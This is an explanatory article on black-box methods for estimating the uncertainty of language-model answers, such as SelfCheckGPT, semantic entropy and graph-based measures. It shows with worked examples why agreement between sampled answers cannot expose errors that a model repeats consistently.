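# Black-Box Uncertainty Methods for Language Models and the Problem of Repeated Errors

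## What can be learned about a model's uncertainty from its text alone?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and some of that text is fluent but false. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a score that tracks how likely it is to be correct. When the score indicates that an answer is doubtful, a system can withhold it, check it against an outside source, or pass the question to a stronger model or a human expert (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*).

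The target model is the model whose answers are being judged. A user with black-box access can send it prompts and read its replies, but cannot see its probabilities, internal states or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Companies offer many of the best-known commercial models only through an API, an interface for other programs, which often returns only text. For users of those models, black-box methods are often the only ones available.

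### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program then draws a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is therefore a product, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give as the classical confidence score for generated text:

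$$C(x, s) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, conditional on the question and on the tokens before it.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A high temperature pushes the distribution towards uniform, and a low one collapses it onto the most probable output (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*).

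This is why the same prompt can give different answers. A sample is one answer drawn with the randomness switched on, and because each token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it, two samples can share their first six words and end in different names. At temperature zero the program takes the most probable token every time. Sampling then has nothing to measure: the model gives its answer with probability one, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that this is no useful measure of confidence. (Even then the text may vary a little. In an API reference for its earlier models, Anthropic warned that results at a temperature of 0.0 are not fully deterministic.)

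### Text, token probabilities, internal states

A user who sees only text can estimate the model's distribution over answers by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. This estimate is rough. If the model gives some rival answer with probability 0.1, ten independent samples will miss it about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Even a perfect estimate would measure how often the model gives an answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. Most of the difficulties with black-box methods come from this difference.

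Some APIs also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms called "logprobs". Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced this feature for Gemini models on Vertex AI, where developers can get logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives. With these, a user can compute the product above from a single sample, or ask the model whether its own answer is true and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

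A user who can't see token probabilities loses a good deal on multiple-choice questions and less on open ones. Kapoor and colleagues tested token-based scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, both with and without the answer choices. In multiple choice, the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones well, and did so better in more capable models. For free answers they used perplexity, a token-probability measure that corrects for length, and it was generally not predictive of correctness. One reason they give is that a model has to spread its probability over every phrasing of the same idea, so a correct answer with many synonyms looks unlikely. The other is that extra words lower the product of the token probabilities, which is 0.73 for three tokens at 0.9 each and 0.35 for ten. The models tested, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral 7B, are now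 old, but both reasons follow from the arithmetic and would apply to any model that writes in tokens.

Internal states are the numbers a model computes between prompt and output. Someone with access to them can train a small network to predict from them whether an answer is correct, or can train the model itself to make that prediction. In practice, only the model's developer has this access unless the weights are public.

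Researchers disagree about which methods count as "black-box." Wang and Zhang restrict the term to methods that use only output an outsider can observe. Kapoor and colleagues also include methods that use token probabilities, because sampling can approximate them, but elsewhere in the same paper they base the distinction on whether a method needs training. Semantic entropy, the entropy of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, is a white-box method in the survey by Liu and colleagues and a black-box method in Wang and Zhang's. Both labels are defensible, since one can weight the groups by token probability or by number of samples. Readers who compare results across papers need to check which version the experimenters ran.

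### What the leading APIs allow

Much of the research assumes that users can at least set the temperature, but as of late 2026 they no longer can on several leading models.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither custom temperature values nor log probabilities. For the wider GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both the temperature and logprobs parameters unless "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model works through before it answers, is "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and OpenAI also lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra. This implies, though OpenAI does not explicitly say so, that users of these three models can still get token probabilities if they give up the reasoning. The restriction predates GPT-6. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support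 removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned some log probabilities, while other models in the GPT-5 series rejected the request with an error about reasoning models.

Google has moved the same way. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported that log probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but were missing from the two newer models. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, got a similar reply about one of Google's newer interfaces. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a specification, but here it agrees with what two developers saw. Google's documentation calls the temperature parameter deprecated and requires developers to remove it for the newer Flash and Flash-Lite models. According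 to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value, so a program that requests temperature zero will run without an error but at a different temperature.

Anthropic's Claude models mostly do not accept a non-default temperature. Anthropic states that setting one returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The software developer Willison, in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, noted that Sonnet 5 had also dropped the temperature parameter, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the parameter can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts it, since a note from November 2026 discusses requests that set it. None of these entries covers token probabilities.

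A user of GPT-6 Astra can still send the same prompt ten times and compare the results, but can't control how much they vary. Wang and Zhang describe a common method that takes the uncertainty score from varied samples and the answer itself from a separate run at low temperature. The low-temperature run is unavailable on GPT-6 Astra, so the answer being judged is also a random sample. The amount of disagreement among samples also depends on a setting the provider chose, so it is risky to reuse a threshold from a paper whose experimenters chose their own.

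### Scoring a question and scoring an answer

An uncertainty score, U(x), measures how unstable the model's output is for a question *x*, while a confidence score, C(x, y), applies to one particular answer *y*. Liu and colleagues show that the two are opposites, as people often assume, only if uncertainty is defined as the negative of the highest confidence that any answer gets.

Even in ordinary cases, uncertainty about a question and confidence in a particular answer can both be high or both be low. Suppose a model gives one answer to question A with probability 0.7 and thirty other answers with probability 0.01 each, and splits evenly between two answers to question B. Entropy, the standard measure of spread, is the sum of −p log p over the answers. With natural logarithms, it is 1.63 for A and 0.69 for B, so A is the more uncertain question by this measure. But the leading answer to A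 has a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for either answer to B. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model that nearly always gives one answer happens to produce a rare one. The question then has low uncertainty, but that answer deserves little confidence. Liu and colleagues note that this is more common in text generation than in classification, because the output is typically a random sample.

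Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs a measure of confidence. Wang and Zhang convert uncertainty scores into confidence scores with a transformation that reverses their order, so that they can compare all methods on the same terms.

### Ranking and calibration

A good confidence score should rank correct answers above wrong ones and match the probability that an answer is correct.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed accuracy. About 80 percent of answers that score 0.8 should be correct, for example. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch, and a value of 0 is perfect. To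 calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

Here are two invented scorers, each applied to the same ten answers, five correct and five wrong.

| Scorer | Score on the correct answers | Score on the wrong answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
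| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Scorer A ranks perfectly and is badly calibrated. Its answers at 0.9 are all correct, a gap of 0.1, and its answers at 0.8 are all wrong, a gap of 0.8, which averages to 0.45. Scorer B is perfectly calibrated, since half of its answers are indeed correct, and useless for telling them apart. (ECE also depends on the bins. If one bin runs from 0.8 to 1, it takes in all of A's answers and the error drops to 0.35, with no change in the scores.)

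B's fault is more serious than A's. With some graded answers, one can relabel A's 0.9 as 1 and its 0.8 as 0, which makes A perfect on both counts. Relabelling can't help B, because B has given every answer the same score.

The difference between scorers A and B appears when the system can abstain, which means withholding an answer whose score is too low. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. With a threshold of 0.85, scorer A has a coverage of 50 percent and makes no mistakes, while scorer B can only be used to answer every question or none.

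AUROC is an average over pairs, so it can hide a small group of very bad cases. If 100 correct answers all score 0.9, and 100 wrong answers are split between 90 that score 0.2 and ten that score 1, the AUROC is a respectable 0.9. But any threshold high enough to remove those ten wrong answers also removes every correct one.

### The evidence open to a text-only user

Wang and Zhang compared 24 black-box methods on four models and four dataset settings, and no method was best in every case. This may be partly because the methods use different kinds of evidence. Repeated samples show how much the model's answers to the same prompt agree. Rephrased questions show whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Stated confidence is the model's own report of how sure it is, either as a number such as "Confidence: 0.78" or in a phrase such as "I am not very sure".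 Other models can answer the same question or criticise the first model's answer. Past answers graded as right or wrong can be used to train an estimator, a separate model that predicts whether a new answer is correct. Outside evidence, such as a document or a database entry, bears on the claim itself rather than on what models tend to write.

These sources matter most for repeated errors, which are false answers whose meaning stays the same in all, or nearly all, of the target model's samples. Tan and colleagues (2025) call them self-consistent errors. In their example, a model keeps giving aluminum as the lightest of the widely used structural metals, when the answer is magnesium.

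## How do methods that compare repeated answers work?

A consistency-based method samples several answers to the same question from the target model and scores how much they agree. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes three steps: drawing the samples, measuring how similar each pair is, and computing a score from the similarities. Methods differ mostly in the last two steps.

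Agreement between answers should go with truth because a model samples its words from probabilities that depend on what it learned in training. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentioned Messi often will give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", the model has no basis for choosing a profession and may spread its probability over many, so one sample may say he is a carpenter and another that he is a lawyer. Facts the model has learned should therefore recur across samples, while invented ones should vary and contradict one another.

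### Checking an answer against the samples

SelfCheckGPT applies this idea to long answers, one sentence at a time. Manakul and colleagues had the model write one answer at temperature 0, then 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. Each sentence of the first answer gets a score, in most versions between 0 and 1, and a high score means the sentence is probably invented.

There are five versions, which differ in how they compare a sentence with a sample. The most common one uses an entailment model, a small auxiliary model that takes two texts and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. The user runs this model, so its logits are available even when those of the target model are not. For a sentence *r* and the *n*-th of *N* samples, let *z*<sub>e</sub> be the logit for entailment and *z*<sub>c</sub> the logit for contradiction. The score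 is the average probability of contradiction:

$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\exp(z_c^{(n)})}{\exp(z_e^{(n)}) + \exp(z_c^{(n)})}$$

The formula leaves out the neutral class, so a sample that doesn't address the sentence's claim still adds a number between 0 and 1 to the average, even though it provides no evidence for or against that claim.

In another version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so if 15 of the 20 samples support it and five do not, it gets 0.25. The version that needs the least compute only counts words, and scores a sentence by its rarest word across the samples. Of the other two, one measures how similar sentences are with a tool called BERTScore, and the other generates multiple-choice questions from the answer and checks whether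 the samples lead to the same choices.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and graded the 1,908 sentences by hand. Some 73 percent contained an error. They measured how well each method detected these errors by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random score would get 73.0, the percentage of sentences with errors. Using the text of 20 samples, the entailment version reached 92.5 and the version that prompts a language model reached 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities for a single answer.

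The test was favourable, though, because GPT-3 had made up everything in many of the passages. A harder task was to find the grossly wrong sentences in the passages that were not entirely made up. On that task, the prompt version scored 53.2 and the entailment version 45.2, compared with 29.7 for chance.

Manakul and colleagues also ran the same comparison with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the 20 samples. For the prompt version, the correlation between its scores for whole passages and the human grades rose from 78.3 to 85.9 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The comparison step had not changed, so the gain came from comparing with a better text. Repeated errors, where samples agree on something false, could account for part of the gain, but so could samples that disagree about something true, and the experiment can't separate the two.

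### Grouping answers by meaning

When answers are short, one can count how many different answers the model gives, treating different phrasings of the same answer as one. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates why phrasings should be merged with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94, which suggests serious doubt, but merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

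Kuhn and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other. They first attach the question to each answer ("What is the capital of France? Paris.") because "Paris." alone is not a statement and implies nothing. They then run an entailment model on the pair in both directions and group the answers only if it returns "entailment" both times.

The program takes the answers one by one and compares each with a single member of every existing group. An answer that matches joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions, and usually far fewer, because most questions produce only a few groups. Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment judgments against 300 hand-labelled answers. The judgments were right 92.7 percent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 percent on CoQA, a set of questions about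 given passages.

Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups. Kuhn and colleagues weighted each group by the summed token-based probabilities of its answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, needed a version for GPT-4, which did not expose token probabilities when they ran their experiments. They replaced the probability of each group with its share of the samples. If *M* samples fall into *K* groups, and group *k* has *n*<sub>k</sub> members, then

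$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{M}, \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

This is the text-only form, and in their tests it did about as well as the original.

If a model is asked ten times which of the widely used structural metals is lightest, and it answers magnesium six times, aluminum three times and titanium once, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). With ten samples, entropy can range from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to 2.30 nats, when they all differ in meaning.

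That last case applies to the model in Tan and colleagues' example that answers aluminum every time. It scores 0, the best possible score, while the model that was right six times out of ten scores 0.90.

Semantic entropy needs an extra step for longer texts, because two samples can cover different facts without contradicting each other. A second biography of the same person, for example, may describe their family where the first described their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each text into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, and they computed the entropy over the three new answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this ranked true and false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

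### When the grouping goes wrong

Entropy depends only on how the answers are grouped, so a mistake by the entailment model directly affects the score. Suppose two of the six magnesium answers also give the metal's density, and the entailment model puts them in a separate group. The groups then contain 4, 2, 3 and 1 answers, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28, even though the answers name the same metals as before. The entailment model could also make the opposite mistake and merge the magnesium and aluminum answers because their wording is otherwise nearly identical. The groups would then contain 9 and 1 answers, and the entropy would be 0.33, which would make the language model seem almost certain even though its answers are split.

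The two-way rule causes splits of the first kind, because a detailed answer implies a vague one but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues report that LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one of the three samples they print and "1 October 1998" in the other two. All three are compatible with the reference answer, 1998, but the method put them in two groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. Three samples in groups of two and one have an entropy of 0.64, while a single group would have an entropy of 0.

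A split can also lead a system to withhold a repeated error by accident. If three of ten aluminum answers add a detail and go into a separate group, the entropy is 0.61, and a system with a low threshold will withhold the answer. But it would also withhold a correct answer that varied in the same way, so these splits don't improve error detection on average.

The rule for grouping also varies between papers. Kuhn and colleagues require the label "entailment" in both directions. Lin and colleagues merge two answers if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, even if the model rates the pair as mostly neutral. Their rule should split answers less often but wrongly merge them more often. They also point out that an entailment model's judgments need not be transitive. The model may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. In that case the groups depend on the order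 in which the program reads the answers.

### Similarity by degrees

One way to make these mistakes less severe is to avoid grouping the answers. Lin and colleagues treat the samples as nodes of a graph and connect every pair with a weight between 0 and 1. The weight can be, for example, the entailment model's probability that one answer implies the other, averaged over both directions. Two partly overlapping answers, such as "Olympia" and "Greece" to a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god, can then have an intermediate weight.

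The simplest of their measures uses the degree of each node, which is the sum of its weights. With *m* samples and a weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> between answers *i* and *j*, the degree of answer *j* and the two scores that follow from it are

$$D_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{ij}, \qquad C_{\text{Deg}}(x, s_j) = \frac{D_j}{m}, \qquad U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j$$

*C*, the confidence in one particular answer, is that answer's average similarity to all the samples. *U*, the uncertainty about the question, is the average distance between two samples.

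In the example with the three metals, if the weight is 1 between answers with the same meaning (including an answer and itself) and 0 otherwise, each magnesium answer has a degree of 6, each aluminum answer has 3 and the titanium answer has 1. Their confidence scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the uncertainty is 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100, or 0.54. If all ten answers were aluminum, each would have a confidence of 1 and the uncertainty would be 0.

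The advantage over grouping appears when the entailment model gives two answers an intermediate score, because a method that groups answers must either merge them or keep them apart. If the entailment model completely separates the two detailed magnesium answers from the other four, the uncertainty rises from 0.54 to 0.70. If it instead gives each pair across that divide a weight of 0.5, the uncertainty rises only to 0.62.

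Lin and colleagues also tried two measures based on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

*W* holds the weights, *D* holds the degrees on its diagonal, *I* is the identity matrix and the λ<sub>k</sub> are the eigenvalues of *L*. When every weight is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, *U*<sub>EigV</sub> is the number of groups, which is 3 for the divided model and 1 for the model that always answers aluminum. With weights in between, it becomes a fractional count of meanings. Ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd scored slightly above 2, and ten answers about the death of the singer Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6. The remaining measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors to place each answer as a point in space and measures its distance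 from the centre.

The choice among these measures made little difference, but the way the weights are computed mattered more. Weights based on entailment did better than weights based on the absence of contradiction, and Lin and colleagues show why with a question about the plague of Athens. The ten answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Such answers don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based eigenvalue measure indicated low uncertainty. The entailment-based one indicated high uncertainty because the answers don't imply each other either.

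The gain was large for a method that needs no training. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA answered about 62 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly. When Lin and colleagues kept only the half of the questions with the best scores on the degree measure, accuracy rose to around 90 percent. They drew 20 samples per question, but three were enough for a clear improvement.

### Which errors the inventors aimed at

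Farquhar and colleagues are the most explicit about what their method is meant to detect, which they call confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation of the same gene.

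They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, such as common misconceptions. They also exclude falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They write that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", so a model that always answers aluminum is outside the method's scope by their definition, whatever the cause of the mistake.

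Lin and colleagues state a similar limit. Their measures describe the distribution of answers the model has learned, and may miss factual errors it picked up from the training corpus. Manakul and colleagues list different limitations for SelfCheckGPT: most of the test passages were about people, one sentence can mix true and false claims, and the prompt version takes a lot of computation. They do not mention false statements that every sample repeats.

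Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect consistent errors, but they could not exclude them from their test, which counted every wrong answer. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal states. Their argument, which seems fair, is that 0.790 is a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers included some it was not meant to find.

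They also conclude that confabulations are probably a principal category of error, because the classifier performed worse than semantic entropy even though it can in principle learn to spot consistent errors as well. This inference depends on the classifier being good at finding consistent errors, and its AUROC of 0.687 over all errors gives little reason to think it was. A classifier that was poor at finding both kinds of error would also have performed worse, even if consistent errors were common. The models in that comparison, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are also several generations old.

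### A comparison on newer models

Wang and Zhang tested these methods in a comparison of 24 methods on four target models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the four datasets, TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA, had open-ended questions, and those in HotpotQA require combining several facts. The fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. For each dataset, they drew 500 questions at random, plus 50 for tuning.

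The methods based on repeated sampling used five samples per question, generated at a temperature of 1. They all evaluated the same answer to each question, generated separately at a temperature of 0.1, so differences in their scores can't come from differences in the answers. On the open-ended questions, GPT-5.1 compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong.

The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the three open-ended datasets and the four models. It leaves out two methods that also rephrase the question.

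| Method | How it compares the samples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Degree of contradiction between the answer and each sample | 78.3 |
| Degree measure | Degree of entailment between all pairs | 78.2 |
| Kernel language entropy | Entailment graph, with half weight for neutral pairs | 78.1 |
| Semantic nearest neighbor entropy | Degree of entailment, without groups | 78.1 |
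| Eigenvalue measure | Entailment graph | 77.6 |
| Eccentricity | Entailment graph | 77.2 |
| SINdex | Groups based on embeddings | 77.1 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Average similarity of embeddings | 76.5 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups based on two-way entailment | 76.1 |

The averages span little more than two points, and the order of the top four is not meaningful. Individual results vary far more. SelfCheckGPT's scores, for instance, range from 72.2 to 84.4 depending on the model and dataset.

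Wang and Zhang conclude that methods based on entailment generally beat those based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and the angle between two lists is used to compare them. But whether an answer is correct often depends on a single name, date or quantity. "Magnesium is the lightest structural metal" and "Aluminum is the lightest structural metal" differ by only one word, so their embeddings are likely to be close, but an entailment model should classify them as a contradiction. An entailment model can also classify two very differently worded sentences as the same answer.

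The explanation is plausible, but semantic entropy doesn't fit it, because it uses entailment and still scores below both embedding methods. The top four methods all use the degree of entailment, while semantic entropy reduces entailment to a yes or no. The small number of samples probably makes this worse. Five answers can be grouped by size in only seven ways (all together, four and one, three and two, and so on), so semantic entropy can take only seven values, and hundreds of questions tie. Ten answers could be grouped in 42 ways. Wang and Zhang found, on Qwen3-4B, that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rises with the number of samples.

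SelfCheckGPT and the degree measure perform almost equally well, although SelfCheckGPT scores the answer itself and the version of the degree measure that Wang and Zhang used scores only the question. An answer generated at low temperature usually belongs to the largest group, so it makes little difference whether one scores the answer or the question. The choice matters more when the answer is itself a random sample, as it has to be on GPT-6 Astra. When Lin and colleagues judged random samples, measures that score each answer typically did better than those that score only the question.

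### What the averages leave out

Wang and Zhang do not separate repeated errors from other errors, so a wrong answer counts the same in their tables whether the five samples all agreed with it or all differed. An AUROC of 78 could therefore come from a method that ranks 56 percent of the wrong answers perfectly and does no better than chance on the other 44 percent.

Some results are consistent with repeated errors being common, but none proves it. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 84.4 for Qwen3-30B but only 72.4 for GPT-5-mini, which answers many more of the questions correctly. Perhaps the better model's remaining mistakes are more often ones it makes every time. Wang and Zhang suggest another reason, that GPT-5-mini may phrase the same answer in more ways, which makes similarity harder to measure. The drop doesn't occur on every dataset, since SelfCheckGPT did about equally well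 on both models on HotpotQA.

Semantic entropy averaged only 69.2 on TruthfulQA, the dataset where one would most expect a model to repeat a misconception. Repeated misconceptions could have lowered the average, but so could the change to multiple choice. To find out, one would have to sort the wrong answers by how consistently the model gives them and compute the AUROC for each group.

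## Why can agreement between samples not reveal a repeated error?

A consistency-based score depends only on the distribution of a model's answers to a question. If two questions have the same distribution of answers, they get the same score, even if the most common answer is true for one and false for the other.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the lightest structural metal. Suppose a model always answers "aluminum" to that question and always answers "iron" when asked which metal has the chemical symbol Fe. Both questions get a semantic entropy of 0, and the degree and eigenvalue measures also score them equally. The aluminum answer is wrong because magnesium is about a third less dense, but none of these measures takes density into account.

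### Scores as functions of one matrix

The same holds for other ways of measuring agreement. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, write semantic entropy, the average distance between answers, the eigenvalue measure, eccentricity and kernel language entropy as functions of a single matrix:

$$a_1, \dots, a_m \sim P(\cdot \mid x), \qquad W_{ij} = e(a_i, a_j), \qquad \text{score}(x) = f(W)$$

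The target model produces *m* answers to the question *x*, the entailment model *e* fills the matrix *W* with one number per pair of answers, and each method applies its own function *f* to the matrix. None of these three steps uses the correct answer. If two questions produce the same matrix, even an elaborate *f* gives them the same score.

One can check this by replacing the word "aluminum" with "magnesium" in all ten answers. Every answer changes from false to true, but all the pairs still agree, so the matrix and the score stay the same. (A real entailment model might give 0.98 to one pair of matching sentences and 0.99 to another. Such differences depend on the wording, and there is little reason to expect them to favour true answers.)

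The argument applies only to scores based on agreement alone. A program that also reads the question could give the aluminum answer a lower score if it had learned from past mistakes that models often get comparisons of metals wrong. But that information would come from the past mistakes, not the ten samples.

The problem also arises when the answers are not unanimous. Xue and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the correct answer, once. The average distance between the answers was 0.183. Counting nine matching answers and one exception gives almost the same value, 1 − (81 + 1)/100 = 0.18. A model that named Rea nine times and Brooks once would get the same score. The degree measure scores each answer separately, and the same counting gives each of the nine wrong answers a confidence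 of 0.9 and the correct one 0.1.

### More samples and higher temperatures

More samples give a better estimate of the model's distribution. Ten samples will often miss a rival answer with a probability of 0.1, but a hundred will almost certainly include it.

Drawing more samples helps with errors that only seemed stable. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of samples from one to 15, the number of errors that stayed the same in every sample fell steeply at first, then levelled off after about ten samples.

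Errors that repeat across many samples are mostly those where the model gives the false answer with a probability close to 1. If it answers "aluminum" to one question and "iron" to another, each 99.9 percent of the time, and only one answer is true, the next sample is equally predictable for both questions. It therefore provides no evidence about which answer is true.

A higher temperature makes answers vary more, which might seem to be a way of breaking up repeated errors. But it spreads out true and false answers alike. Suppose an answer is one token long, and the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 and a single rival 0.01. Dividing the logits by a temperature *T* has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 2, the preferred answer has a probability of

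$$\frac{0.99^{1/2}}{0.99^{1/2} + 0.01^{1/2}} = \frac{0.995}{0.995 + 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

and the rival has about 0.09. The chance that ten samples all give the preferred answer falls from 90 percent to 38 percent. If that answer is "aluminum", the samples will now usually disagree, and a strict system will withhold the answer. But if it is "iron", the samples will disagree just as often, and the system will withhold a correct answer.

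Temperature matters when two distributions differ in a way that a few samples don't show. A low temperature can hide uncertainty. At a temperature of 0.25, for example, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes 0.97 to 0.03. A high temperature can bring out differences among unlikely answers. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.99 and the rest is split evenly among ten rivals, a temperature of 2 lowers the preferred answer to 0.76. If a single rival has all the rest, the preferred answer falls only to 0.91. This would help to detect errors if false answers tended to have more rivals than true ones, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

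The sampling temperature also affects which errors count as repeated. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5. In the one-token case with two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of a false answer from 0.9 to about 0.99. The chance that all 15 samples give that answer then rises from 21 percent to about 83 percent.

### The error rate among unanimous answers

An invented example shows what repeated errors cost a system that trusts agreement. Suppose a model gives a stable true answer to 60 percent of questions and a stable false answer to 8 percent. On the remaining 32 percent, its answers vary. With enough samples, the unanimous answers are exactly the stable ones, and the share of them that is wrong is

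$$\frac{8}{60 + 8} \approx 12\%$$

With fewer samples the share is higher, because some of the questions whose answers vary get unanimous answers by luck. Suppose that the most common answer to each question of this kind has a probability of 0.7 and is true half the time. The table ignores the small chance that all the samples agree on a less common answer.

| Samples per question | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
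|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.4% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 11.8% |

Going from five samples to 20 removes nearly all of the lucky agreement. Going from 20 to 1,000 would change almost nothing.

Agreement still helps lower this system's error rate. If the system gave the most common answer to every question, it would be wrong 24 percent of the time. Answering only when the samples are unanimous halves that rate and leaves about a third of the questions unanswered. But the system can't be any stricter, because a unanimous answer already has the highest possible agreement score, so a user who needs an error rate of 5 percent can't get it from agreement, however many questions they are willing to leave unanswered.

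### The limit on AUROC

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how well agreement can rank answers. Assume that every correct answer is unanimous, that a share *s* of the wrong answers is unanimous too, and that all the other wrong answers get lower scores. AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one. With probability 1 − *s*, the wrong answer is not unanimous, so the correct one wins and counts as 1. With probability *s*, the two tie, which counts as one half. Therefore

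$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - s) \cdot 1 + s \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

If a fifth of the errors are repeated, the limit is 0.9. Tan and colleagues report 16,620 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-72B on TriviaQA, of which 4,824 were repeated errors. These counts give an *s* of 0.29 and a limit of 0.855. Both limits are illustrations, since real models don't meet the assumptions.

Real models don't give every correct answer unanimously. If a share *u* of the correct answers is unanimous, a correct answer ties with a repeated error with probability *u* and scores lower otherwise. The limit is then 1 − *s* + *su*/2, which is 0.88 when *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.8.

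If the repeated errors are the only wrong answers in the test, the AUROC is *u*/2, which is worse than chance (below 0.5) if any correct answer varies. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors across four models and two datasets. Two of the eight values were slightly above 0.5, so a few of the repeated errors must have had less than a perfect score when they computed the entropy.

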